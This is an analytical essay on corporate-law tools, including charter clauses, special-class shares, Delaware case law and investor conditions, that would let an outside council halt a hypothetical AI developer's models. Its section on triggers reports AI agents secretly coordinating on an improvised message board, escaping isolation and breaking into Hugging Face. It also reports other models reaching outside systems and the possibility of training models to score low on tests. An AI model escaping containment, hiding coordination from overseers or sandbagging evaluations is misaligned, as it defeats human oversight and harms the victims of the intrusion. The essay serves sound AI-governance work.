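Activists have had their clearest successes against closed-end funds. A closed-end fund is a company that invests in shares or bonds and lists its own shares on an exchange. It does not buy back its shares on request, so investors who want to leave must sell to someone else, often at a discount to the value of the fund's investments. An open-end fund pays investors that full value, called net asset value, on request. If a closed-end fund owns investments worth $100 per share and its shares trade at $80, an activist who buys at $80 and forces the fund to liquidate or become open-end earns about 25%.

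*Activist Arbitrage* (Bradley, Brav and colleagues, 2008) studied 142 American closed-end funds that invested in shares, and counted 127 attempts to open or liquidate them between 1988 and 2003. The average discount was about 20% before an attempt and 5.6% three years afterwards, counting an opened fund as having no discount. Large discounts tend to shrink anyway, so the study compared the targeted funds with others that started with similar discounts but faced no attempt. After three years, the targeted funds' discounts were more than 8 percentage points lower. Among the funds that stayed closed, the advantage disappeared by the second year, so the lasting gain came from funds that were actually opened or liquidated.

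The study gives no overall success rate. An earlier version, *Costly Communication, Shareholder Activism, and Limits to Arbitrage* (Bradley, Brav and colleagues, 2006), reports that eight openings, 13.8% of the total, were proposed by the funds' own managers without public pressure. This implies about 58 openings, a little under half the number of attempts. The estimate is rough because the two versions may count cases differently.

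Most managers resisted. In the earlier version, about 61% of the openings came only after dissidents had taken over the board. A staggered board, on which only some of the directors face election each year, added almost three years to the time an activist needed. Shareholders also needed to talk to one another, but until 1992 federal rules severely restricted what they could say about a coming vote. Activists targeted only 3–4% of the funds each year in the early 1990s, and the share rose to about 30% by 1999. The Tarn Council doesn't need to find thousands of allies before it can act.

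The Growth Fund of Spain had a clause that resembles a right to stop. Its trigger was precise, but it led only to a vote that the managers were free to oppose. If the fund's discount stayed above 10% for twelve weeks and a holder of at least 10% of the shares made a written request, the managers had to propose opening the fund. Both conditions had been met by early 1996. The managers held the vote but opposed the proposal, which needed three-quarters of all outstanding shares and got 30%. The fund's largest shareholder, a German bank, then campaigned for seats on the board and won them by almost five votes to one. In 1998 the new board proposed opening the fund, and shareholders agreed by about 11.4 million votes to 0.2 million.

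### Saba Capital's campaign in Britain

Britain's investment trusts are also closed-end funds, and many must hold a continuation vote every few years, in which shareholders decide whether the trust should continue. If they vote no, the board has to propose a winding-up or some other reorganisation. Shareholders can vote no without anyone having to prove that the managers have done something wrong.

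Saba Capital, an American hedge fund led by Boaz Weinstein, bought large stakes in seven trusts and, without waiting for continuation votes, asked the other shareholders to replace the trusts' boards. By February 2025 it had lost all seven votes, according to Morningstar's *UK Investment Trust Industry Completes Clean Sweep Against Saba Capital*. In the last, at Edinburgh Worldwide, 63.8% of the votes went against Saba, according to interactive investor's *Final Baillie Gifford investment trust rejects US activist*.

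But boards that had beaten Saba still had a large, unhappy shareholder. That May, CQS Natural Resources Growth & Income offered to buy back all its shares at net asset value, which Hedgeweek's *Saba strikes exit deal with CQS Natural Resources Growth & Income Trust* describes as Saba's fifth success of the year. If investors had tendered more than 60% of the shares, the board would have proposed liquidating the trust, according to AIC's *CQS plans 100% tender in ‘standstill agreement’ with Saba*. AIC's *Farewell Saba! CQS Natural Resources halves post tender offer* reported that holders of 46% took the cash, and the trust carried on at about half its former size.

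Saba's aims began to look different in February 2026, when it blocked Herald, another of the seven trusts, from offering every shareholder a full cash exit. The offer needed 75% of the votes, and Saba used its stake of more than 25% to stop it, according to Baxter (2026), in *Saba blocks Herald trust’s exit plan*. Holders of more than a quarter of Herald's shares got cash through a later offer, as Investment Week reported in July in *Quarter of HRI shareholders cash out but 'core' backers remain after tender* (2026).

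Saba also began to win control. In June its nominees replaced the board of Impax Environmental Markets on a turnout of 44% (Investment Week, *Impax Environmental Markets board ousted and replaced by Saba nominees*, 2026). Edinburgh Worldwide's shareholders had rejected Saba again in January, but with only 53.2% of votes against it (Portfolio Adviser, *Edinburgh Worldwide IT shareholders reject Saba proposals*). Excluding Saba's own stake of about 30%, 92.7% of votes were against. By November the two trusts were planning to merge under Saba's lead (Sanders, *‘Puppet master’ Saba to lead combined Edinburgh Worldwide and Impax Environmental Markets trust*, 2026).

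Another investor, Weiss Asset Management, was unhappy with this outcome. Its *Open Letter to Saba Capital Management, L.P* (2026) pointed out that Saba had campaigned to replace Edinburgh Worldwide's board on a public commitment to let all shareholders cash out. Saba's campaign as a whole has been profitable, and its fund for British trusts returned 42% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Boaz Weinstein's Saba gains 42% from UK investment trust activism*. An investor with enough votes to force a liquidation may also have enough to take over, and may prefer to. The same could happen at an AI developer if an investor promised to close it and then won control of the board.

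### Private funds and SPACs

Private equity and venture capital funds usually last about ten years, with a possible extension of a year or two. Many also have a no-fault dissolution clause, which lets investors end the fund early without proving misconduct. This requires a large majority, and the Institutional Limited Partners Association, which represents investors in such funds, has recommended three-quarters of the investors by value. Investors seldom use the clause because a hurried sale of private companies may fetch a poor price, but having it gives them a strong bargaining position with the manager.

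A special-purpose acquisition company, or SPAC, has a stricter deadline. It raises money from the public, holds it in a trust account and looks for a private company to merge with, usually within about two years. If it finds none, it must return the money. Pershing Square Tontine Holdings, the largest SPAC, found no merger partner and returned $4 billion in 2022. If a SPAC does find a partner, investors who dislike the deal can redeem their shares for a portion of the trust account.

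The right to redeem depends on honest information. In a 2022 case about the SPAC that merged with MultiPlan, a healthcare company, investors alleged that the SPAC had not told them that MultiPlan's largest customer was building a competing business. The Court of Chancery let them sue on the ground that they could not properly decide whether to redeem without such facts. A SPAC's founders have a reason to conceal bad news as the deadline approaches, because their own shares become worthless if there is no merger.

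Liquidation works in these vehicles largely because the assets are easy to price and sell. A fund that owns listed shares can sell them on the market, and a SPAC's trust account holds cash or short-term government debt. Nobody has to forecast a business's profits to calculate what each investor should receive. The investments also keep most of their value when the fund closes, whereas an operating company may lose staff and customers as soon as it announces a liquidation.

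A fixed date also helps, because managers must then persuade investors to let them continue. Managers know years ahead when they may have to pay, so they have less excuse for not having the money. Without a date, the investors who want to leave must organise a campaign, and managers can gain years by resisting it.

### ThoughtWorks and the missing cash

In 2000 a group of venture capital funds invested $26.6 million in ThoughtWorks, a software consultancy whose most valuable asset was its staff. If the company had not gone public within five years, the funds could require it to buy back their preferred stock "out of any funds legally available therefor". The dot-com crash ended the plans for a public offering, and the investors demanded their money. By 2010 the company owed them $66.9 million, including dividends.

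ThoughtWorks did not have that much cash and could not borrow it. Each quarter its board took advice and decided how much it could safely pay. Over sixteen quarters it set aside $4.1 million, about 6% of the total. The investors sued for the whole amount. Their expert said the company had a surplus of at least $68 million. Surplus is roughly the amount by which a company's assets exceed its debts and stated capital.

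In *SV Investment Partners, LLC, et al. v. Thoughtworks, Inc* (Laster, 2010), the Court of Chancery ruled for the company. Surplus is an accounting figure, so a company can have a surplus without having cash to pay investors. The court held that funds are legally available only if the company has cash, or can readily get it, and can pay it out without breaking the law or becoming insolvent. To overturn the board's figure for available funds, the investors would have had to prove bad faith, unreliable methods or an error so large that it amounted to fraud. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the result in 2011 but did not decide whether "funds legally available" means the same as "surplus", according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *SV Investment Partners, LLC v. ThoughtWorks, Inc* (2012).

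An AI developer could easily be in the same position. Suppose Tarn is worth $20 billion and an investor has the right to redeem shares for $2 billion, but Tarn needs all its cash for salaries and computing contracts. The investor might receive almost nothing for years, and Tarn's board would decide how much to pay. The board could also sign more computing contracts, which would reduce the available cash and expand the work that the investor wanted to leave.

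### ODN and the efficient breach

Oak Hill, a private equity firm, controlled the internet company ODN Holding and could prepare for redemption in advance. It had paid $150 million for preferred stock in 2008 and could require ODN to redeem it starting in February 2013. In 2011 Oak Hill dismissed the chief executive and had the company cut costs. The next year ODN sold two of its four businesses and kept the proceeds instead of reinvesting them. It redeemed $45 million of Oak Hill's stock in 2013, then sold its main business in 2014 and used all $40 million from the sale for further redemptions. Eventually ODN was a shell company with about $10 million and one website.

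Frederick Hsu, a co-founder who owned common stock, sued Oak Hill and the directors for putting redemption ahead of the company's growth. In 2017 the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss most of the case, even though the company had a contractual duty to redeem the stock, according to Potter Anderson's *Frederick Hsu Living Trust v. ODN Holding Corp*. The directors still owed duties to the common stockholders when deciding how to handle that contract. They might conclude that the company would do better to break the contract and pay damages (an "efficient breach"), as Weil's *Frederic Hsu Living Trust v. ODN Holding Corp* (2020) explains.

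Hsu lost after a ten-day trial. Laster (2020), in *The Frederick Hsu Living Trust v. ODN Holding Corporation*, found that Oak Hill and the directors had treated the common stockholders fairly. The company had declined because its industry changed and it faced competition, chiefly from Google, and reinvesting the cash would probably not have created value for the common stockholders. The case is therefore a poor example of investors destroying a healthy business, but it shows how a redemption right can change a company's strategy two years before anyone can exercise it.

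If the Tarn Council had only a contractual right to a pause, Tarn might decide to finish a training run and pay damages because the run was worth far more to it. This is called an efficient breach, and it matters more for AI because damages would not contain the model. The Council therefore needs a court to order the halt.

### TransPerfect's forced sale

TransPerfect, a translation company, was highly profitable when the Court of Chancery ordered its sale in 2015. Its founders, Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe, distrusted each other completely. Elting owned half the shares, and Shawe and his mother owned the other half. The founders were also the only directors, so neither could outvote the other. The court concluded that their feud threatened the business with irreparable harm and appointed a custodian to sell it.

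The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the order in 2017, with one judge dissenting. Shawe won the auction and bought Elting's half for $385 million, which valued the company at $770 million. TransPerfect kept growing under his control and had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2021.

The court wanted to protect a good business from its owners, and it succeeded. An outsider who hoped to stop an AI developer by creating a deadlock could expect a court to protect the developer in the same way. The custodian would look for a buyer who could run the company well, and that buyer might be the person the outsider wanted to restrain.

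### Investor conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's investors avoided some of these problems by negotiating their conditions before they paid. OpenAI needed a great deal of money, but its nonprofit controlled the business and investors' profits were capped. In two large funding rounds, investors set deadlines for changing this structure.

| Funding round | Amount | Deadline for restructuring | If OpenAI missed the deadline |
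|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion, at a valuation of $157 billion | Two years after the investment | Investors could ask for their money back |
| March 2025, led by SoftBank | Up to $40 billion, at a valuation of $300 billion | 31 December 2025 | The total could fall to $20 billion |

Missing both deadlines could therefore have cost OpenAI $26.6 billion. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, was in a stronger position than the 2024 investors because it had not yet paid most of its investment and could pay less at the end of the year. The 2024 investors would have had to recover money that OpenAI might already have spent on computers and staff.

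OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, about two months before SoftBank's deadline. The investors' terms were only part of the cause, because the company also had its own reasons to restructure. The terms did not determine the whole outcome either. In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped a plan to end the nonprofit's control, and SoftBank did not withdraw. But the deadlines made delay very expensive, and they gave anyone negotiating against the attorneys general a simple argument for finishing quickly. An exit right puts pressure on a company to do what the holders of that right want, and these investors wanted OpenAI to be able to pay them unlimited returns.

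### What carries over to an AI developer

The profit motive that drives activists at closed-end funds would usually work against closing an AI developer. **Illustration, with invented figures:** Tarn is worth $20 billion as a working company. If it closes and sells everything, including its model weights, it raises $12 billion. If it destroys the weights, it raises $4 billion. An investor with 10% of the shares would have:

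- $2 billion if Tarn carries on;
- $1.2 billion if it closes and sells the weights;
- $400 million if it closes and destroys them.

Such an investor would vote against closure and, if closure became unavoidable, would press Tarn to sell the weights. Investors might support closure if Tarn were failing, but a cheap sale to a rival would then be especially likely. They are therefore poorly suited to hold a right to wind down a developer for safety reasons, though they can be useful allies if they also fear large losses from an accident.

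The price of the assets matters much less for a pause, since nobody has to value Tarn to stop one of its models. The best feature of a continuation vote, its fixed date, would carry over well. Tarn's certificate could require the Council's consent every two years before Tarn trained a more powerful model, so that training would stop if the Council did nothing. Like a SPAC's founder, Tarn's managers would then have a motive to hide bad news as the date approached, so the Council would need its evidence from the outside Evaluator.

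Investors who want to protect safety could also copy SoftBank. Suppose a foundation promises Tarn $500 million in five yearly instalments, each due only if the Council's share still has all its powers. The foundation could withhold an instalment without suing, whether or not Tarn had spare cash. To recover money it had already paid, the foundation would be better off as a lender than as a preferred stockholder, because a lender does not have to wait for "funds legally available" before suing for repayment. These terms would not stop Tarn if other investors were willing to replace the money. They would work best while Tarn was small, or if several of its main funders insisted on the same condition.

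## Writing the right so that it binds and lasts

A foundation that pays Tarn only while the Council's share keeps all its powers depends on the document that sets out those powers. The same right to a 180-day halt could survive several changes of owner or disappear in the next merger, depending on which document Tarn's lawyers put it in.

### Five instruments

Tarn could write the halt as a general rule in its certificate of incorporation. The rule would bind the company, its directors and every stockholder, including people who buy shares later. Anyone can order a copy of the certificate from the state. But unless the certificate says otherwise, the board and the holders of a majority of the shares can together delete the rule.

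A special-class share also gets its powers from the certificate, but they belong to whoever holds the share. Section 242 of Delaware's corporation law (in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation* subchapter) protects them by requiring a class vote on amendments that would harm the class's "powers, preferences, or special rights". OpenAI's Class N stock and Anthropic's Class T stock are both special classes of this kind.

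The Delaware Supreme Court interpreted this protection narrowly in a 2024 case about Fox and Snap. Stockholders complained that the two companies had, without a class vote, taken away their right to sue officers for carelessness. The court held that the right to sue was not a "power" of their class, according to Morris James' *Delaware Business Litigation Report*. Tarn's certificate should therefore say expressly that the halt is a power of the Class S share. If another article instead gave the power to the Council by name, a court might find that no class vote protected it.

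A contract binds only the parties who sign it. Neither Tarn nor the Council can change it alone, but together they can change it quickly and without telling anyone else. A company that later buys Tarn's model weights is not bound by the contract unless it agrees to be.

A trust binds its trustees but not Tarn. It is a good way to organise the holder of the right, but the holder still needs a share or a contract to enforce that right against the company.

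In a court-supervised settlement, the two sides of a lawsuit agree on terms and a judge turns them into an order. The order binds the company, its officers and anyone who knowingly helps them break it, and violators risk punishment for contempt. A party that wants to change the terms must persuade the judge, in federal court usually by showing that the facts or the law have changed significantly. California's suit against OpenAI could end this way, but a drafter cannot plan on such an order because someone has to sue first.

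| | Whom does it bind? | How does the holder enforce it? | Is it public? | Who can amend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter provision | The company, its directors and all stockholders | A suit in the Court of Chancery, if the holder has standing | Yes | The board and a majority of shares, unless the certificate requires more |
| Special-class share | The same | A suit by the holder of the share | Yes | The same, plus the holder if the change harms its powers |
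| Contract | The parties | A suit for damages or an order to perform | Usually not, though listed companies must file important ones | The parties together |
| Trust | The trustees | A suit by the enforcer or a beneficiary | Usually not | Whoever the trust's terms and state law allow |
| Court-supervised settlement | The parties, and people who knowingly help them disobey | A request to the judge to punish contempt | Usually | The judge |

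### When someone else may overrule the directors

Under Delaware law, directors manage the company "except as may be otherwise provided" in the corporation law or the company's certificate of incorporation. Bylaws and board policies cannot create this exception. Under section 102 of the corporation law, the certificate of incorporation may also limit the directors' powers and make its own terms depend on outside facts, including a decision by "any person or body", as long as it clearly sets out how those facts affect its terms. Tarn's certificate of incorporation can therefore make the halt depend on the Evaluator's certificate.

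If the certificate uses this exception to give a board's powers to someone else, that person also takes on the board's duties. Tarn's stockholders might argue that the Council owed them a duty of loyalty and broke it by stopping a profitable model. A Delaware statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Agreements restricting discretion of directors*, applies a similar principle to close corporations, which have only a few owners. Stockholders who restrict the directors by agreement take on the directors' liability for the decisions they control.

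A drafter can reduce this risk by writing the halt as a limit on what Tarn may do without the Council's consent, so that the Council does not manage the company. The certificate should also say that the Council may decide on safety grounds alone. Delaware's courts have not ruled on this wording in a clause like Tarn's.

**The Moelis case.** Many companies have put outside vetoes in contracts instead. In 2014 the investment bank Moelis & Company signed an agreement with its founder that required his approval for eighteen kinds of decision. A stockholder sued nine years later. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery held all eighteen vetoes invalid because they took too much authority from the board and were not in the certificate. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling*, by Neff, Gerber and colleagues, reports that the ruling cast doubt on thousands of similar agreements.

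Delaware's legislature responded within months. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024) added section 122(18), which lets a company make three kinds of promise to its current or prospective stockholders:

- that it will not do certain things;
- that it will get someone's consent before doing them;
- that it, or someone else, will act or refrain from acting in a certain way.

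The company must receive something of value in return. The section took effect on 1 August 2024 and covers earlier contracts too, except those already in litigation.

Section 122(18) has four limits that matter to the Council. First, it covers only contracts with stockholders, so anyone without a share has to rely on the company's general power to make contracts and on older case law. The Council should therefore sign as the holder of its Class S share. Second, a contract cannot contradict the certificate, and a later amendment to the certificate might disable the contract. Third, the section allows remedies against the company but not against its directors. Fourth, directors keep their fiduciary duties, and a court may refuse to enforce a contract if they broke those duties by signing or performing it.

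On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling without deciding whether the vetoes were valid. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (2026) explains that the court distinguished void terms, which a company could never lawfully adopt, from voidable ones, which it could have adopted by another method. Moelis could have put its founder's vetoes in the certificate, so they were at most voidable. The suit came too late because a stockholder normally has three years to challenge a voidable term, and the plaintiff had waited nine.

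The latest appellate ruling is the Delaware Supreme Court's 7 May decision in *BRP Group, Inc. v. Wagner* (2026). Ruby Wagner had challenged a similar agreement more than three years after BRP signed it. According to *Stockholders Agreement Challenge Ends Like Moelis* (2026), she conceded that it was too late to attack the agreement's general validity but argued that she could still challenge particular uses of it. The court held that she had sued too late and sent the case back to settle her lawyers' fee. On 8 June it refused to rehear the appeal.

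These rulings are a reason to put the right in the certificate, because the Supreme Court in Moelis found no mandatory rule of Delaware law that would have kept the vetoes out of a certificate. They are less reassuring about the use of a veto. As Gibson Dunn note, the court left room for challenges to particular uses after the deadline for challenging the contract itself has passed. Tarn's investors could therefore sue on the day of the Council's first halt, even if nobody had objected to the clause for ten years. None of the cases involved an outsider who could stop a company's main business, so the result of such a suit is hard to predict.

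A company under pressure may also try to weaken the right by agreement. Laster (2026) approved a settlement in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc.*, a case involving an insurance company whose founders could veto mergers, large share issues and other major decisions. A stockholder had sued after the company appointed the founders' son as chief financial officer and its shares fell by more than a fifth in a day. The settlement lets the board act without the founders' approval if it reasonably decides that its fiduciary duties require it to.

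That exception, called a fiduciary out, sensibly protects against a founder who favours his family, but it would defeat a right to stop an AI developer. Tarn's directors could decide that their duty to stockholders required them to keep training, and the Council would have to prove in court that they had been unreasonable. The Council should refuse to sign a contract with a fiduciary out and should also have the halt written into the certificate, because directors' duties do not entitle them to disobey it.

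### Two vetoes already in use

A golden share is a special-class share that gives its holder a veto over certain decisions. Governments have often kept one when privatising a strategic company. Holland & Knight (2025) give Britain's share in BAE Systems and France's in Thales as examples and describe golden shares as rare in the United States.

The American government obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company for nearly $15 billion. The government can appoint and remove one independent director. The company needs the government's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, close factories, send production or jobs abroad, or reincorporate overseas, according to Fortune (2025). Other vetoes protect $10.8 billion of promised investment and, until 2030, employees' base salaries, according to Newsio's *Trump now wields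 sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025).

The certificate names Donald Trump personally. While he is president, he or someone he chooses must consent in writing. When he is not president, the Treasury and Commerce departments decide, according to S&P Global. Trump chose William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to give this consent (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*). In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that U.S. Steel had dropped a plan to stop processing steel at Granite City, Illinois, after the Commerce Secretary told the company that Trump would use his veto.

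Tarn's drafter can copy several features of this arrangement. The powers are in the certificate, a separate agreement with the government supports them, and the holder does not have to prove that the company has done anything wrong. But the government had unusual bargaining power, because Nippon Steel needed its approval for the purchase. U.S. Steel also has a single owner, so there are no outside stockholders to complain about the veto. And the share mostly keeps factories open, whereas the Council needs to stop something already running, which a veto over new decisions would not do. Naming one politician is best avoided, since a company could wait for him to leave office or try to win his favour.

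Some steward-owned companies use a narrower veto. Steward-ownership, which is best known in Germany, lets the people who run a company control it but not sell it for their own profit. In the veto-share version, they keep about 99% of the votes, and a foundation holds the remaining 1% in a special share that lets it block a sale of the company or a change to the ownership rules. Ecosia, a Berlin search engine, adopted this arrangement in 2018, with the Purpose Foundation holding the veto share.

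The foundation has no say over products, staff or budgets, so founders can easily accept its veto, and one foundation can hold shares in many companies at little cost. It also needs very little information, because the company must ask for its consent before a sale or an amendment. The Council could protect the wording of Tarn's certificate with equally little money and information. But to use the halt, the Council also needs to know what has happened to a model on Tarn's computers, so its clause has to provide for records and money.

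### A sample clause

The following article expands the one-sentence halt in Tarn's certificate. The $20 million is an invented figure.

| Part | Text | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | "The Tarn Council holds the only Class S share. It may transfer the share only to an independent nonprofit with the same purpose." | An institution can outlast its founders, and Tarn cannot buy the share. |
| Trigger | "The holder may act once the Evaluator certifies in writing that a model has escaped its test environment." | A judge has to find only that the certificate exists. |
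| Order | "If the holder so orders, neither the Company nor any company it controls may train, use or copy that model for up to 180 days without the holder's consent." | The words limit Tarn's powers without making the Council its manager. |
| Access to records | "Within 24 hours of a request, the Company shall give the holder and the Evaluator the logs, test results and interviews with staff that they need to assess an escape or check compliance." | A stockholder's ordinary right to inspect records is slow and may not cover server logs. |
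| Funding | "The Company shall keep $20 million in an escrow account, on which only the holder may draw, for experts and lawyers." | Tarn cannot cut the money off during a dispute. |
| Court order | "A breach would cause harm that money cannot repair. The Court of Chancery may order the Company to comply." | Tarn cannot finish the training run and offer damages. |
| Amendment | "The Company may not change, waive or avoid this Article, by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise, without the holder's written consent." | The bar covers indirect routes as well as amendments. |

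Tarn should repeat these terms in a contract with the Council under section 122(18). The certificate binds future stockholders to them, while the contract can hold details that may need frequent changes, such as the format of the logs. The contract should also send disputes to the Court of Chancery. Section 122(18) would allow private arbitration instead, but an arbitrator cannot punish anyone for contempt, and the dispute would probably stay out of public view.

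When Tarn adopts the clause, it should put the money in an escrow account, which a third party controls. If the Council had to ask for money during a crisis, Tarn might say it had no cash to spare, as ThoughtWorks told its investors. Section 102 gives the Council some further protection by barring a certificate from making a stockholder pay the company's legal fees in a dispute about its internal affairs.

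Delaware judges usually respect a statement that money could not repair the harm, but they can still decide that question for themselves. The Council would have a strong argument either way, because it makes no profit from Tarn and its damages would be hard to calculate. Section 122(18) remedies are available only against the company, but this matters much less once the judge has issued an order, because an officer who knows about the order and keeps the model running risks being held in contempt.

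### Five ways round the clause

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how quickly a public commitment can disappear. Musk incorporated it in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. Its stated purpose was a material positive impact on society and the environment, and Nevada law required a yearly assessment and public report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

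MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reported in 2025, from state records, that xAI had dropped its public benefit corporation status by May 2024. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI in an earlier case for abandoning its own public mission. In February 2026 his rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI. SpaceX is not a benefit corporation, and it had moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas two years earlier.

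The loss of xAI's benefit status removed a duty and a source of public information, and no outside body had to agree to it. It did not remove a right like the Council's, because the status had never given an outsider the power to stop xAI. The purchase would have weakened the status even if xAI had kept it, because when a Delaware PBC becomes a wholly owned subsidiary, its parent is the only stockholder left that could sue over the balance between profit and public benefit.

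Tarn could try similar routes, and three more. Each needs its own clause.

| Way round | What Tarn could do | Clause that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Merger | Merge with a company that has no Class S share | "The Company may not merge without the holder's consent, and the surviving company and its parent must first adopt this Article." |
| Reincorporation | Become a Nevada or Texas company with a new charter | "The Company may not change its legal form or its place of incorporation without the holder's consent." |
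| Transfer to an affiliate | Copy the weights to a sister company outside Tarn's control | "The Company may not sell, license or copy model weights to anyone who has not agreed to obey orders under this Article." |
| Dilution | Issue more Class S shares, or add directors to outvote the Council's three | "Without the holder's consent, the Company may not issue another Class S share, create a class that can override it, or change the number of directors. The holder's rights do not depend on the size of its stake." |
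| Dropping PBC status | Delete the public benefit by an ordinary stockholder vote | "The Company may not give up its PBC status or change its public benefit without the holder's consent." |

The merger clause is the most important. Delaware courts treat a merger as a separate procedure from an amendment, so a merger can cancel a class's rights without that class's vote unless the certificate says otherwise. In Elliott Associates v. Avatex (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court gave preferred stockholders a vote on a merger because their certificate covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* quotes almost the same words from U.S. Steel's certificate.

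The 2024 Act made the danger a little greater. When a merger converts all of a target's shares into cash or other property, the target's board no longer has to approve the surviving company's new certificate, and the buyer can write it. If Tarn's merger clause did not apply, the buyer could leave the Class S share out of it.

A transfer to an affiliate is the way around the right that best suits AI. Delaware requires a stockholder vote when a company sells all or substantially all of its assets. In Stream TV v. SeeCubic (2022), an insolvent company had agreed to hand its assets to a business set up for its secured creditors. The Delaware Supreme Court enforced the class vote in the company's certificate and refused to make an exception for insolvency, according to Morris James. But copying model weights leaves the originals in place, so Tarn could argue that it had not sold anything. The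 clause therefore has to mention copies. It also has to bind the recipient, because an order against Tarn alone would not stop a sister company from running the model.

Dilution can end a right if its terms require the holder to keep a minimum stake. At Goosehead, the founders' vetoes last only while they own at least 10% of the common stock. That is reasonable for founders, whose interest in the company shrinks as they sell, but the Council owns a single share and would fail any such test from the start.

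Section 242 already gives the Class S holder a vote on creating more Class S shares, unless the certificate takes that vote away. It does not clearly protect the holder against a new class with stronger powers, or against a larger board. If Tarn increased its board from five directors to nine and the other stockholders elected the four new ones, the Council's three directors would become a minority.

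Delaware removed its two-thirds requirement for dropping PBC status in 2020, and a simple majority is now enough, as Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) explains. If Tarn dropped the status, it would still have its Class S share, and the halt would still bind it. But its directors would lose much of their legal freedom to put safety ahead of stockholders' profits and would have a stronger reason to fight the Council's orders.

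None of these clauses can physically prevent a transfer. If Tarn secretly copied its weights to a company abroad, the Council might win in a Delaware court and still have no practical way to retrieve them. Consent rights work best on events that leave a public record, such as a merger or an amendment. For other events, the Council depends on the access to records that its sample clause provides.

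### Leaving room for change

A clause that nobody can amend would also be dangerous. Tarn might adopt a new training method that the word "model" does not cover, or the Evaluator might go out of business. The sample clause lets Tarn and the Council correct such problems together. It should also name a successor to the Council, because if the Council dissolved and nobody held the share, no one could order a halt or agree to an amendment.

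The Council's consent creates a different weakness, since Tarn may persuade it to give up the right. Tarn could offer a large donation to the Council's other work, or warn that a vital investor will leave unless the clause is removed. If Tarn also issued a special share to the backup trust, any change to the halt could require the consent of both holders. Tarn would then have to persuade two bodies with different funders, although useful amendments would also take longer.

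Investors may ask for an end date, like those on some of the promises at U.S. Steel. A fixed end date would work badly at Tarn, because the company could delay its most dangerous work until the right expired. A better concession is a review every five years, at which the Council must publish its reasons for keeping or changing the clause. The right would continue unless both holders agreed to end it.

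Tarn should adopt all of this before it raises much money. Its founders can then approve the clause themselves, and later investors will buy their shares knowing about it. The three-year period for challenging the accompanying contract as a whole would also start early, and might end before Tarn trained a model that anyone wanted to stop.

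## Setting the conditions that trigger the right

The Tarn Council can halt a model only after the Evaluator certifies that the model has escaped its test environment. Other triggers could let the Council use this power every two years, after a bad test score, or whenever it became worried enough. The conditions that are easiest for a judge to check are often also the easiest for a company to avoid.

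### Six kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example at Tarn | How clear is it? | How could Tarn game it? | Who controls the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Training of more powerful models stops every two years unless the Council consents | Completely clear | By rushing risky work through before the date | Nobody needs any |
| Measured threshold | A model reaches a set score on a hacking test | Clear while the test remains valid | By testing weakly, or training the model to score low | Tarn, unless an outsider runs the test |
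| Incident | A model gets into a computer that it had no permission to use | Clear once the facts are known | By not looking, or by calling the incident minor | Tarn, and sometimes the victim |
| Missed duty | Tarn fails to hand over its logs within 24 hours | Very clear | By sending useless records on time | The Council, which knows what it received |
| Evaluator's finding | The Evaluator certifies an escape | Clear to a judge, though experts may dispute the finding | By restricting access, or choosing a friendly evaluator | The Evaluator, as far as its access goes |
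| Holder's judgment | The Council concludes that a model is too dangerous | Unpredictable | By lobbying the Council or withholding bad news | Mostly Tarn |

An incident seems the most natural trigger, but the company may fail to notice or understand it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers at two advocacy groups, has pieced together how OpenAI missed the warning signs before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since 12 May. A team at OpenAI noticed but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which wiped the message board, and resumed the evaluations three days later. After the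 attack, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to the police.

An outside evaluator with live access to the logs might have raised the alarm in May or June. An evaluator that had to wait for OpenAI to report an incident would have started in late July, by which time some of the evidence was gone.

The clause's definition of an incident should cover any access to a computer or network that Tarn had not authorised for that model, whether or not there was a barrier to break. According to Not For Private Gain, models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after someone accidentally left them in an environment with no sandbox (the sealed-off part of a computer system where developers test software). Tarn could argue that such a model had not "escaped its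 test environment", because nothing had confined it.

A certificate from a competent, independent evaluator avoids many of these problems, but there are few candidates. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes external review of its risk reports as an experiment, because no established organisations or procedures exist for it. OpenAI's later *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the pilot group of outside assessors who will work on site. Tarn could borrow Anthropic's conditions for choosing reviewers, which exclude organisations with a financial interest in the company and individuals with close personal ties to its staff. It should also let the Council choose the Evaluator, since a firm that Tarn can dismiss has a reason to be lenient.

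### The 2% rule for banks

American bank law has a numerical trigger for closing a bank. Under the "prompt corrective action" rules in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, regulators sort insured banks into five categories by capital. A bank falls into the lowest category, "critically undercapitalized", when its tangible equity is 2% of its total assets or less. Regulators set that threshold, which is the lowest the statute allows. Tangible equity is roughly what the owners would have left if the bank paid all its debts, excluding assets such as goodwill that can't be sold separately. A bank with $10 billion in assets would reach the threshold when its tangible equity fell to $200 million.

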